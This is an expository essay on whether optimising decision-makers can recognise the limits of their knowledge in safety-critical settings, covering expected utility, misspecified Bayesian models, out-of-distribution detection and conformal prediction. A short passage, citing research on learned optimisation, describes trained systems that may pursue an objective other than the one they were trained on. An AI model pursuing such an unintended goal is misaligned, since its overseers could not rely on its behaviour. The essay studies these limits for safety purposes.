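# Whether optimisation can recognise the limits of its own knowledge in safety-critical decisions

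## What an optimising decision-maker is, and what would make a limit fundamental

An optimising decision-maker, or optimiser, scores its options against an objective and chooses the one with the highest score. The objective is a function that gives each outcome a number. Economists call it utility, researchers in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) call it reward, and statisticians reverse the sign and call it loss. Economics, control engineering and artificial intelligence all use this approach, including for decisions in which a mistake can kill. Researchers disagree about what an optimiser does at its epistemic boundary, the point beyond which its information no longer supports the decision it is about to make.

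Some critics think optimisers cannot recognise or respect this boundary, and they want a different foundation. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, denies that norms can govern optimisation-based systems, and Ibias (2025), in *Optimisation Is Not What You Need*, urges AI researchers to look beyond optimisation methods. Other researchers treat the failures as engineering problems. *Breaking the Epistemic Trap* (2026) proposes systems that seek information about their surroundings, and *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that returns control to a trusted mentor when optimising looks risky.

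### The parts of an optimiser

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes it as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality and lists four major challenges: infinite or unbounded value, goods that no common scale can compare, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk.

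An optimiser of this kind has five parts. Its options are the acts open to it. Its model lists the states the world could be in and the outcome of each option in each state. Its probabilities give every listed state a weight, and the weights sum to one. Its objective, U, turns outcomes into scores. The selection step then computes the expected utility of each option a,

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(a, s), summed over every state s in the model,

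and takes the option for which EU(a) is largest.

A problem in which one decision leads to another has the same parts as a single decision. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual formalism, the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each pair of state and action. The optimiser compares policies (rules for which action to take in each state) and picks the one with the highest expected total reward.

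Suppose, as an invented example, that a system diagnoses a patient from test results and must then either treat the patient or refer them to a clinician. Treating scores +1 if the diagnosis is right and −20 if it is wrong. Referral scores −0.5 for the delay and the clinician's time. If p is the probability that the diagnosis is right, treating has an expected score of p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−20), or 21p − 20. This exceeds −0.5 only when p is above 19.5/21, about 0.929. At p = 0.90, treating has an expected score of −1.1, so the system refers. At p = 0.95, the expected score is −0.05, which is still better than −0.5, so the system treats.

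The threshold depends on the scores. If the penalty for a wrong treatment is 200 instead of 20, the system needs p above roughly 0.9925 before it treats. Ordinary maximisation can therefore produce a good deal of caution without any extra rule, but all of that caution depends on p, which the formula takes as given.

### Optimisation in training and optimisation at the moment of choice

The word "optimisation" has another sense, the training of machine-learning systems. Engineers run a training algorithm that adjusts a system's parameters until its loss on past cases is low. This algorithm is an optimiser, but the system it produces may not be.

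*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap is not an optimiser in this sense, because although a designer chose its shape to keep water in a bottle, the cap does not search through anything. Neural networks that classify images are generally not optimisers either. Training selects them for low error, but they do not search through alternatives themselves.

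Engineers could build the treat-or-refer system either way. They could train one network to output "treat" or "refer" directly, with the scores above as its objective, or they could train a network to estimate p and add a short program that compares 21p − 20 with −0.5. The two systems might agree on every patient in a test. But if the score for a wrong treatment changed from −20 to −200, the system with the explicit comparison would move its threshold at once, while the other would behave as before until somebody retrained it. This follows from Hubinger and colleagues' general point that a trained system's output no longer depends on the training objective once training ends.

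It may depend on some other objective that training happened to produce. In one of their examples, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and we can't tell which from good scores in those mazes. *Reward is not the optimization target* makes a similar point about reinforcement learning: reward shapes a network's computations but need not become what the network pursues.

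Whether a trained system compares options when it acts is an empirical question, and there is good evidence that at least one system does. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. The network had no built-in model of the game, yet simple linear classifiers reading its internal activity could predict which squares the agent would later push boxes from, and in which direction. In some levels the network formed a plausible route, abandoned it as infeasible and built a longer one. When the researchers altered these internal plans, the agent's moves changed accordingly. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a study of the same type of network, cautions that other architectures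 and other games may yield a quite different algorithm. It also found that a small change to an obstacle could switch the network's chosen plan for no apparent reason.

Arguments about the limits of optimisation often shift between two senses of the word, training a system and choosing between options. Ibias defines an optimisation method as a process that builds a mapping to minimise a loss, so his results concern training. Sarma also starts with training, specifically the tuning of language models on human ratings, but concludes that each output is "exhaustively determined by maximizing an objective function", which is a claim about choice. That conclusion needs separate evidence, because a flaw in how a loss shapes a network may be absent from a system that compares options explicitly, and the explicit comparison may have flaws that no training loss explains.

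### Chance, ignorance and what the model does not list

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance and remains even for someone who knows the true probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more or better information could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast the toss of a coin with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who doesn't know Swahili might give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary would remove the uncertainty only about the word.

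A single probability does not show the difference. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin known to be fair with a coin of wholly unknown bias. Averaging over every possible bias gives the unknown coin a probability of one half too, so the two look the same. A second-order prediction, which is a distribution over the possible values of p, distinguishes them. The treat-or-refer system would still make no use of this distribution, because 21p − 20 is linear in p and only the average of p affects the expected score.

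The loss matters when the system can gather more information. Take two patients, both with p = 0.90. Long experience shows that one in ten people with the first patient's findings has some other disease, and no available test separates them. A blood test would settle whether the second patient's diagnosis is right, but nobody has run it. With only two options, the system refers both patients, scoring −0.5 each. If it can also order the test, the second patient's expected score rises to 0.85 before the cost of the test, because nine times in ten the result supports treatment and scores +1, and otherwise the system refers. No available test would improve the first patient's expected score. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that Bayesians often call the source of uncertainty irrelevant when an agent must decide at once, but answer that real agents can often refuse, delay or gather information. The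 example supports their answer for gathering information. The option to refuse at a fixed score alone does not make the source matter, but it would if the clinician knew more than the system about one patient and not about the other.

Whether an uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic can change with how the problem is set up. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap on one measured feature, so that even a perfect predictor must sometimes guess. Adding a second feature separates the classes completely and removes the apparent randomness. Schools of thought also disagree about how to classify errors caused by a badly chosen model. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, reports that some count these errors as aleatoric because more data will not remove them, while others object that a better model would. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*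 (2024) recommends replacing the two-way split with measures of uncertainty derived from the decision at hand and its loss.

For safety, the most useful correction to the phrase "reducible by more data" is that more of the same data removes only part of epistemic uncertainty, and removing the rest requires a different source of data. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a world with two regions. All the training cases come from region 0, where the labels are fair coin flips. A hidden bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, fixes the label in region 1. Whether a learner has seen ten training cases or ten million, it still gives the two possible labels in region 1 equal probability, because none of those cases carries any information about the bit. A single observation from region 1 reveals the bit. Similarly, a large archive of adult medical records may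 contain nothing about how a drug acts in newborns. Young also finds that if a small share η of the training cases does come from region 1, the number of cases needed grows in proportion to 1/η.

An unlisted possibility is a state, cause or outcome that the model does not contain and so gives no probability. Hüllermeier and Waegeman imagine a coin whose toss can come out as "invalid" under a new rule. A learner could have measured the coin's bias to any precision and still have no probability for that outcome. In the treat-or-refer case, the unlisted possibility might be a disease absent from the system's list. The probabilities of the listed diseases sum to one without it, so p can be 0.97 for a patient whose actual disease is not on the list. Steele and Stefánsson's book *Beyond Uncertainty* examines reasoning under such limited awareness.

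### Why rare and irreversible harms change the problem

*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) defines safety as the reduction of both risk and epistemic uncertainty for outcomes severe enough to count as harms. Risk here means expected loss under a known distribution, so minimising average loss addresses risk but not epistemic uncertainty. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) explains that this is seldom a problem for a web portal choosing its top news story, because the portal has billions of training cases, can experiment freely and does little harm with a bad choice. A system for medical diagnosis or prison sentencing makes fewer predictions, often about people whom its training data may not represent, and each error is serious.

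An average score barely reflects serious harm to a small group. Suppose the diagnostic system wrongly treats every patient in a group that makes up one in 10,000 of the population. The average score is then only 0.0021 per patient lower than if the group were treated correctly, even though the score for each patient in the group is −20. Developers are also unlikely to notice the error in testing, because a random sample of 5,000 records has about a 61% chance of containing no patients from the group. Varshney and Alemzadeh observe that in regions of the input space with no training cases, the learned function depends entirely on assumptions built into the method.

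More observation can usually reduce ignorance, but irreversible harm also limits this remedy. What is learned from a patient's death comes too late to help that patient. If one act affects a whole population or destroys an industrial plant, there may be no later case in which to use what was learned.

Human institutions face the same difficulty. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) classifies safety decisions by how much evidence can bear on them, with epistemic uncertainty dominating as systems become less familiar. Licensing authorities routinely decide on critical systems that do not yet exist, using mature theory and evidence from predecessors and components. For an unprecedented kind of system, they would have no predecessors or mature theory to draw on, and they could not check their answer or the argument for it against experience.

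### Four meanings of "fundamental"

A limit can apply to every decision-maker with the same information. Given only Young's records from region 0, a clinician, a committee or a machine that maximises nothing would also be at fifty-fifty about region 1. Only new information helps here, so replacing the optimiser gains nothing. Young's case also shows that a learner can lack knowledge and still recognise the lack, since one with the right model reports a probability of exactly one half.

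A limit of optimisation as such would apply to every decision-maker that scores its options and takes the highest-scoring one, whatever its objective, model or data, but not to some other decision-maker with the same information. Sarma claims a limit of this kind, "a formal constraint inherent to what optimization is". Of the four meanings, this one gives the most direct reason to adopt a different theory of decision, but it is the hardest to establish. The objective can be almost any function, so a proof has to cover them all. The proof also has to concern how the system works internally, because an observer can describe any behaviour as maximising something. Hubinger and colleagues note that even a bottle cap perfectly maximises the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. If optimisation were defined that loosely, the limit would also apply to whatever the critics propose instead.

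A limit of one formulation disappears when designers change the loss, the data or the options but keep the maximisation. The two-option system gave the same answer for a patient whom a blood test could help and one whom no test could help, and adding the test as an option fixed this. Young's case is also a limit of one formulation if the designers can collect data from region 1. Anyone judging whether a limit is fundamental therefore has to state what they are holding fixed.

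Finally, "fundamental" sometimes describes a practical difficulty, where a remedy exists but needs too much data, time or computation. Badings and colleagues cite an example: when a decision-maker sees only part of the state it is in, no algorithm can compute the optimal policy in every case. This is a theorem, so faster hardware will not change it. Restricting the search to policies with finite memory makes the problem solvable, though the resulting policy may score lower and finding it can still take a great deal of computation. The theorem also concerns the exact optimal policy, which a safe decision may not require.

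## What the model leaves out, and whether a system can notice it

The expected-utility formula adds up scores over every state in the model, so somebody has to list the states before an optimiser can start. Leonard Savage proposed axioms in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) that decision theorists still use to justify the formula, but he thought this requirement severely restricted his theory.

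### Small worlds and large worlds

Savage explained the restriction with two proverbs. His theory follows "Look before you leap", and the opposing view is that you can cross a bridge when you come to it. His son quotes both in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), a reply to John Kay and Mervyn King's long critique of the axioms. In *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds* (2007), the economist Ken Binmore uses the proverbs to define a small world as one where it is always feasible to look before leaping, and a large world as one with bridges that nobody can cross in advance.

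Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply his theory outside a small world. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, explains why. The axioms require only that a person's choices be consistent with one another. A gambler who feels lucky at roulette can satisfy all of them with probabilities that are far from the real frequencies. Any trust the probabilities deserve comes from work done before the axioms apply. The decision-maker imagines each piece of information that might arrive, considers what she would then believe, and revises her opinions until they are consistent. In a large world she cannot finish this work. With only 30 yes-or-no findings, a clinician would have more than a billion combinations to consider, even if she already knew which findings mattered.

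Binmore argues that Bayes' rule, the standard method of learning from evidence, depends on this preparation too. The rule calculates posterior probabilities by multiplying the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observed data under that hypothesis, then rescaling the results so that they sum to one. Someone who has thought through every possible observation has no reason to depart from the rule when one of them occurs. But anyone who meets an event whose implications they never explored would be foolish not to think again, and their new opinion need not be the one the rule gives.

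Binmore's objection does not extend to Bayesian statistics where similar priors have worked well in similar cases, or to Bayesian decision theory applied to games, which are small worlds almost by definition. A diagnostic system with a long record in one clinic may work in conditions close enough to a small world for the theory to serve it well. The problem arises when the system is used outside those conditions and nothing in its calculations reflects the change.

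### How evidence can make a learner sure of something false

Suppose a learner considers two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 30% of the time or 60% of the time, and starts by giving them equal odds. The true rate is 50%. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the odds in favour of 0.6 are

(0.6/0.3)^50 × (0.4/0.7)^50, or about 790 to 1.

Each head doubles the odds and each tail multiplies them by 4/7. After another 100 tosses with the same result, the odds are about 630,000 to 1 in favour of 0.6. The arithmetic is correct, and 0.6 is the better predictor of the two. But the probabilities of the listed hypotheses have to sum to one, so any probability that 0.3 loses goes to 0.6 and none can go to the true value, which isn't listed.

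An optimiser would act on this confidence. A bet that pays 1 on heads and loses 1.2 on tails gains an average of 0.12 per toss if the rate of heads is 0.6, but loses an average of 0.10 at the true rate of 0.5. The learner takes the bet, and each batch of evenly split tosses increases its confidence that this is the right choice.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior eventually concentrates on a set of hypotheses that Berk called the asymptotic carrier. This set depends on the model, the prior and the true distribution of the data. It contains only the true value when the model is correct, but it may contain several hypotheses when the model is wrong, and the posterior may then never settle on a fixed division of probability between them.

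The members of this set are the hypotheses closest to the truth as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the logarithm of the ratio of an observation's true probability to its probability under the hypothesis, averaged over data from the true distribution. For the coin, the divergence is about 0.020 for the hypothesis of 0.6 and 0.087 for 0.3. The difference of 0.067 per toss adds up to the logarithm of 790 over 100 tosses. In *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) extended the result to very flexible models and calculated how fast the posterior concentrates.

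A posterior can fail to settle when two hypotheses are equally far from the truth. Suppose the candidates for a coin's probability of heads are 0.4 and 0.6, and the true value is 0.5. The odds for 0.6 are then 1.5 raised to the number of heads minus the number of tails. That difference drifts at random, and after 10,000 tosses it is typically around 100 in either direction, which gives odds of 1.5^100, or about 4 × 10^17 to 1, for one of the hypotheses. The learner is nearly certain almost all the time, yet it will keep switching between the two hypotheses if the tosses continue. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gives conditions under which a posterior does converge to a single point even though the model is wrong.

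A wrong model can still give the right answer to the question that matters. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a Bayesian who estimates a curve from noisy data can recover the right curve even when wrongly assuming that the noise is normally distributed. An omission does harm if it affects the quantity the decision depends on. It would in the treat-or-refer example, because leaving out a disease makes p too high.

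### Whether the omission can show from inside

A stronger claim is that no system can detect what its own specification leaves out. Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, calls the specification a frame, meaning the variables, categories and type of model that an analyst chooses before any inference starts. Fauriat argues that what lies outside the frame does not widen the error bars, because "it does not appear at all". A confidence interval covers only what the model includes. Sensitivity analysis varies the quantities already in the model, and averaging over several models still requires someone to choose the models.

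Fauriat's best illustration is the old example of a turkey that a farmer feeds every morning. The turkey grows more confident with each feeding that food will come, and is most confident just before the farmer kills it for a holiday meal. It has made no statistical mistake, and nothing in its data could have warned it. Fauriat argues that any procedure for testing whether a frame is adequate has the same problem, because it needs its own list of things to check, and that list may also leave something out. He applies the argument to every reasoning system, human or automated. His paper synthesises existing literature, in prose he credits to a language model, and contains no theorem or experiment of its own, so the argument depends on its reasoning alone.

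The coin is a counterexample to the strongest reading of the claim. If the rate is 0.6, then 100 tosses should give about 60 heads, with a standard deviation of 4.9. Fifty heads or fewer would occur about 3% of the time, so that result would be suspicious but not decisive. If 1,000 tosses give 500 heads, the result is 6.5 standard deviations below the expected 600, yet the posterior odds for 0.6 over 0.3 are about 10^29 to 1. The data overwhelmingly favour 0.6 over 0.3 even though they also show that 0.6 is false, because posterior odds only compare the hypotheses on the list. Statisticians therefore also run predictive checks, which compare the data with what the leading hypothesis predicted and do not require a rival hypothesis.

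Fauriat allows for such checks and cites the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi, who recommend using them to revise the model. But he thinks the practice depends on the analyst's disposition, which no closed procedure can replace. He has a point, because every check tests some features of the data and ignores others. A coin that alternated between heads and tails would give exactly 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, so it would pass a fairness check based on the number of heads, although counting runs would reveal the pattern. No finite set of checks catches every omission, but that doesn't mean a system can catch none. The turkey example shows only that some omissions leave no trace in the data before they do harm.

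Another of Fauriat's cases lies between the coin and the turkey. A clinical model performs well on patients like those in its training data, and then a hospital uses it on a population with a different range of disease severity. Calibration figures from the original patients cannot reveal the failure, but somebody can detect it by comparing the model's predictions with outcomes at the new hospital, once there are enough of them. By then some patients will have received bad advice, and it may be too late to prevent the irreversible harms discussed earlier.

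### Reserving probability for the unknown

Another reply to Fauriat is to have the learner reserve some probability for a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", and let the evidence raise or lower it. But Bayes' rule requires the probability of the data if the catch-all were true, and "none of the above" doesn't by itself specify that probability.

The learner can supply one by giving the catch-all some content. Suppose it means that the coin has some other rate, with every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand, and has a prior of 1%. The hypotheses 0.3 and 0.6 share the other 99%. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the catch-all still has just under 2%. After 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, it is more than 500,000 times as probable as 0.6. The learner has slowly discovered from its own calculation that its two original hypotheses have failed. But this catch-all covers only coins with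 a constant rate, not a coin that alternates or a toss that a new rule declares invalid. Giving the catch-all enough content for Bayes' rule just adds more hypotheses to the learner's list.

A catch-all can change a decision even when it has no content. Suppose the designers of the diagnostic system reserve a fixed 2% for diseases not on the list. The probability p that a listed diagnosis is right can never exceed 0.98. With a penalty of 20 for wrong treatment, the system still treats its clearest cases, because the threshold for treatment is only 0.929. With a penalty of 200, the threshold is about 0.9925, so the system refers every patient. The reserve makes the system more cautious when the possible harm is greater. But it adds the same caution for a textbook case as for a bizarre one, because the system has no information about which patient is more likely to have an unlisted disease.

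Reserving probability also leaves open what to do when someone names the missing possibility. Under a rule that decision theorists call reverse Bayesianism, the learner keeps the ratios between the old hypotheses and takes the new one's share from all of them in proportion. If someone suggests 0.5 to the learner with the coin, the odds of 0.6 over 0.3 stay at 790 to 1, but the rule does not fix the share that 0.5 should get. If the learner gives 0.5 the same prior as the others and reconsiders the first 100 tosses, it will favour 0.5 over 0.6 by about 7.7 to 1, and its confidence in 0.6 will fall from above 99% to under 12%.

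Keeping the ratios is reasonable for the coin, but Binmore's argument about large worlds suggests that it will sometimes be wrong. He sees no reason why someone who had not thought everything through beforehand could not rationally reverse her judgement of which of two events is more likely, when she learns something that changes her whole set of possible states. Suppose a clinician takes a rash as strong evidence for measles, then learns of a new disease that explains it. She should lower her probability for measles, but her probability for a broken wrist need not change. Besides Steele and Stefánsson's book, a chapter of *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* (2017) examines learning procedures that stay open to changes in their own concepts. These procedures address how to revise a list of possibilities after a discovery, but not how to make the discovery.

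### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Engineers often design a system to flag inputs that differ from its training data, so that a person can deal with them. This task, called out-of-distribution detection, is more modest than identifying what is missing from the model. Engineers train the detector only on familiar inputs, but in use an unknown share of its inputs comes from a different source.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether any algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs in general. They count detection as learnable if an algorithm, given enough training data, comes as close as we like to the best detector available to it. It must do so for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration. Learning theorists set the same kind of standard for ordinary classification, where many methods meet it.

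No algorithm meets this requirement in this setting if the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap, so that the same input could come from either. Suppose they coincide, and let α be the share of unfamiliar inputs. A detector that accepts everything has an error rate of α, and one that flags everything has an error rate of 1 − α. The better choice depends on whether α is above or below one half, and the training data contain no information about α. The theorem covers any class of detectors that offers at least two different rules for what to flag.

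Overlap matters a great deal for safety because an unlisted disease may produce the same test results as a listed one. In that case, neither a detector nor a clinician could flag the patient from those results alone, and only a further test would distinguish the two diseases.

Fang and colleagues then assume that the distributions never overlap, and prove that detection can still fail. Their theorem has three conditions. For every input, the class of detectors must contain one that would flag it. The class must have a finite VC dimension, a measure of flexibility equal to the largest number of points that its detectors can label in every possible way. There must also be no upper limit on the number of inputs that a detector in the class can accept as familiar. Under these conditions, no algorithm can learn detection for all non-overlapping pairs of distributions. Detection is therefore harder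 than ordinary classification, which a finite VC dimension normally makes learnable. For detectors built from standard fully connected neural networks, they show that detection is learnable in this setting if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

Digital images meet that last condition, since a grid of pixels can show only finitely many pictures. But *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the work, shows that in the simplest finite case, with a single familiar class, detection is learnable only if the set of detectors contains almost every conceivable one. It also proves similar limits for the AUC, a popular benchmark score that measures the probability that a random familiar input ranks as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one.

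These theorems concern a single algorithm that must succeed against every possible kind of novelty, but a particular hospital faces a much smaller range. Fang and colleagues also consider the case where only finitely many familiar distributions are possible. They find that detection is then learnable exactly when, for each familiar distribution, one detector can do nearly as well as possible on the familiar data and on every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany it. Their theory also supports detection for images that differ clearly from the training images in both content and style. They conclude that we should not expect a universal algorithm and that different settings need different algorithms.

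*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows more clearly how much the designers must assume. It uses a weaker standard of success, under which the amount of data needed may differ from one distribution to another with no common upper limit. Even then, the absence of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough. The paper shows why with a cautious procedure that accepts an input only if no possibility consistent with the training data would make it unfamiliar. If unfamiliar inputs may lie arbitrarily close to familiar ones, the procedure can accept only exact copies of its training cases.

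Detection becomes possible if the designers assume a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If every unfamiliar input lies more than a known distance τ from every familiar one, the same procedure can safely accept anything within τ of a training case, and with enough data it accepts nearly all familiar inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri get similar results when the two distributions do not overlap and at least one of them has a smoothly varying density. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of known maximum size, a fixed amount of data is enough for all cases.

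Garov and Chaudhuri report that detection works reasonably well on benchmarks, and suggest that this may be because benchmark data have convenient properties of this kind. If so, a good benchmark result is evidence that a system can detect novelty like the benchmark's, but weaker evidence that it can detect a subtle change, such as a new scanner that alters images only slightly.

When unfamiliar patients are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false, and benchmark scores can hide this. Suppose a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar patients and 5% of familiar ones, and that one patient in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Among 100,000 patients, it flags 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 4,995 familiar ones. Fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct, and clinicians who receive them may soon start ignoring them. The AUC would be the same if half of all patients were unfamiliar, because it does not depend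 on how common they are.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction attaches a range to each prediction, with a guarantee about how often the range contains the true outcome. It is attractive for safety because it assumes nothing about the shape of the data's distribution. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a doctor who tells a patient to expect a drug to lower their blood pressure by 10–15 mmHg.

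Split conformal prediction, the simplest version of the method, divides past patients into two groups. It fits a prediction rule of any kind to one group, then applies the rule to the other, say 99 patients, and sorts the errors by size. For 95% coverage, it takes the 95th smallest error. If that is 6 mmHg, the range for every new patient is the rule's prediction plus or minus 6 mmHg.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 99 patients and the new one is equally probable. The new patient's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. The guarantee holds even for a bad prediction rule, but the ranges are then wide.

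Exchangeability is the assumption that fails when conditions change. If the 6 mmHg margin comes from adult data and the next patient is a newborn, the new error need not rank randomly among the old ones. The method still outputs plus or minus 6 mmHg, with no sign that the guarantee no longer holds. Fauriat points out that the method cannot itself confirm that new cases resemble the old ones.

Even without any change, the guarantee holds only on average over patients. Suppose 4% of patients are under 25, and the ranges are always wrong for them but right for 99% of everyone else. Overall coverage is still just above 95%. Barber and colleagues observe that a patient with an inaccurate prediction is not comforted to learn that accurate predictions for other people balance it out.

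Ideally, coverage would be 95% for each patient, given that patient's features. Barber and colleagues recount proofs by Vladimir Vovk, and by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, that this is impossible in any useful form without assumptions about the distribution. A method that guaranteed it for every distribution would have to give ranges of infinite expected length for almost every combination of features, except any single combination that has a positive probability. An exact combination of continuous features has almost certainly never occurred before, so unless we assume that similar patients have similar outcomes, past data cannot rule out that the outcome jumps at that point.

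A compromise would be 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to demand 99.5% coverage overall. Misses then affect at most 0.5% of all patients, and even if they all fell within one tenth of the population, only 5% of that tenth would get a wrong range. But this requires more patients. With 99 patients in the second group, 99.5% coverage would require the 100th smallest of 99 errors, which doesn't exist, so the method has to output an infinite range. It needs at least 199 patients before the range is finite. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can produce ranges that are essentially shorter on average than those from this sort of crude solution.

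The limit is less strict if the guarantee only has to cover certain groups, such as sets of patients who resemble one another. Barber and colleagues modify the split method to do this, and show that how narrow the ranges can be depends on how complicated the collection of groups is. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) restates the impossibility result and describes many recent attempts to get beyond average coverage. For a hospital, this means naming in advance the groups that matter and collecting enough data on each. Newborns, for example, get their own guarantee only if someone has listed them as a group.

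### Whether these limits belong to optimisers

None of these theorems depends on the decision-maker scoring options and taking the best. Berk's theorem covers the use of Bayes' rule on an incomplete list, whatever the learner then does with its beliefs. Fang and colleagues define an algorithm as any mapping from training data to a detector, and the conformal results cover any method of turning past data into ranges. A committee of doctors that drew only on the same records would face the same bounds. In practice, committees often do better because they have other knowledge, such as how newborns differ from adults. An optimiser with that knowledge in its model would benefit too. Robust decision-making, which looks for actions that turn out tolerably across many scenarios, also needs somebody to list the scenarios.

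If an optimiser's list of hypotheses leaves out the truth, its choices can make the omission harder to correct, because they affect what it observes. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) studies learners whose actions influence their data. Which wrong hypothesis is closest to the truth depends on the learner's mix of actions, which depends in turn on the hypothesis it favours. Berk's result shows where beliefs end up if behaviour stabilises, but it does not establish that behaviour will stabilise. The same problem applies to anyone who acts on their beliefs, even if they are not trying to maximise anything.

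The problem most specific to optimisation is that an optimiser may assign zero value to searching for what it has left out. Suppose the diagnostic system could request an expert review, with a penalty of 0.1, that would reveal any disease missing from its list. If the listed probabilities sum to one, the review is certain to find nothing under the system's own model. Its expected benefit is therefore zero, and the system never requests it, however often unlisted diseases occur. Designers could get round this by imposing a review from outside, for example after a run of bad predictions.

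A reserve inside the model would have the same effect. Suppose the system reserves 2% of its probability for unlisted diseases, and this is the only remaining doubt about a patient. Without a review, the system treats the patient and scores −20 in the 2% of cases where the disease is unlisted. With a review, it refers those cases and scores −0.5. The expected gain is 0.02 × 19.5, or 0.39, well above the 0.1 that the review takes off the score, so a system that simply maximises its expected score now orders the review. The refusal to search is therefore a limit of the formulation that treats the list as complete. The system's probabilities for the listed diseases cannot determine the size of the reserve, but hospital records of how often a confident diagnosis proved wrong because the disease was not on the list would give a first estimate.

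## Training a system to report its own ignorance

Engineers would rather have a system report how well founded its probabilities are than estimate such a reserve themselves from hospital records. They usually train a system to do something by choosing a loss that rewards that behaviour. This works for probabilities, but a system's confidence in its own probabilities is much harder to train.

### Losses that reward an honest probability

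The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of q therefore loses (1 − q)² or q². If the forecaster believes that the event has probability p, the expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.9 expects a loss of 0.09 from reporting 0.9, 0.10 from reporting 1 and 0.25 from reporting 0.5.

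A loss is a proper scoring rule if reporting one's true belief gives the lowest expected loss, and it is strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier score is strictly proper, as is the logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is also a natural choice, but it is not proper. Someone who believes an event has probability 0.9 expects to lose 0.18 by reporting 0.9 and only 0.10 by reporting 1, so this loss rewards exaggeration.

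A strictly proper loss elicits only one probability, which is the same for a coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) notes that a predictor's forecasts can match the observed frequencies perfectly even when it cannot tell apart coins with opposite biases.

### What the proposed second-order losses reward

A system can express the difference by making a second-order prediction, which is a distribution Q over the possible values of p. For yes-or-no questions, engineers often have a network output the two parameters of a Beta distribution. Beta(1, 1) is flat, so every value of p is equally likely. Beta(50, 50) has a narrow peak around one half, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. To train the network, the engineers need a loss that compares Q with the yes-or-no outcome of each training case.

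Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) examined two kinds of loss that researchers had proposed. The simpler kind averages an ordinary loss over values of the probability p drawn from Q, the distribution the system reports. With the Brier score, the average equals (m − y)² + v, where y is the outcome, m is the mean of Q and v is its variance. Any doubt about p therefore adds v to the loss, whatever the outcome. After a single toss that lands heads, the system minimises its loss by being certain that the coin always lands heads. Bengs and colleagues proved that for common losses such as the Brier score, the best prediction puts all its weight on one value of p, however few cases the system has seen.

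The other kind of loss adds a penalty for confidence, equal to a constant λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Q and the flat distribution. If the penalty applies to every training case, as in the proposed losses, the best Q for a coin is roughly a bell curve around the observed frequency of heads, with a standard deviation of √(λ/2) regardless of the number of tosses. With λ = 0.02, the standard deviation is 0.1 after either ten tosses or ten million. With λ = 0.00002, it is about 0.003 even after ten tosses, when Bayes' rule with a flat prior would give about 0.14. Designers could reduce λ as the data accumulate, but Bengs and colleagues object that this again controls the system's uncertainty from outside.

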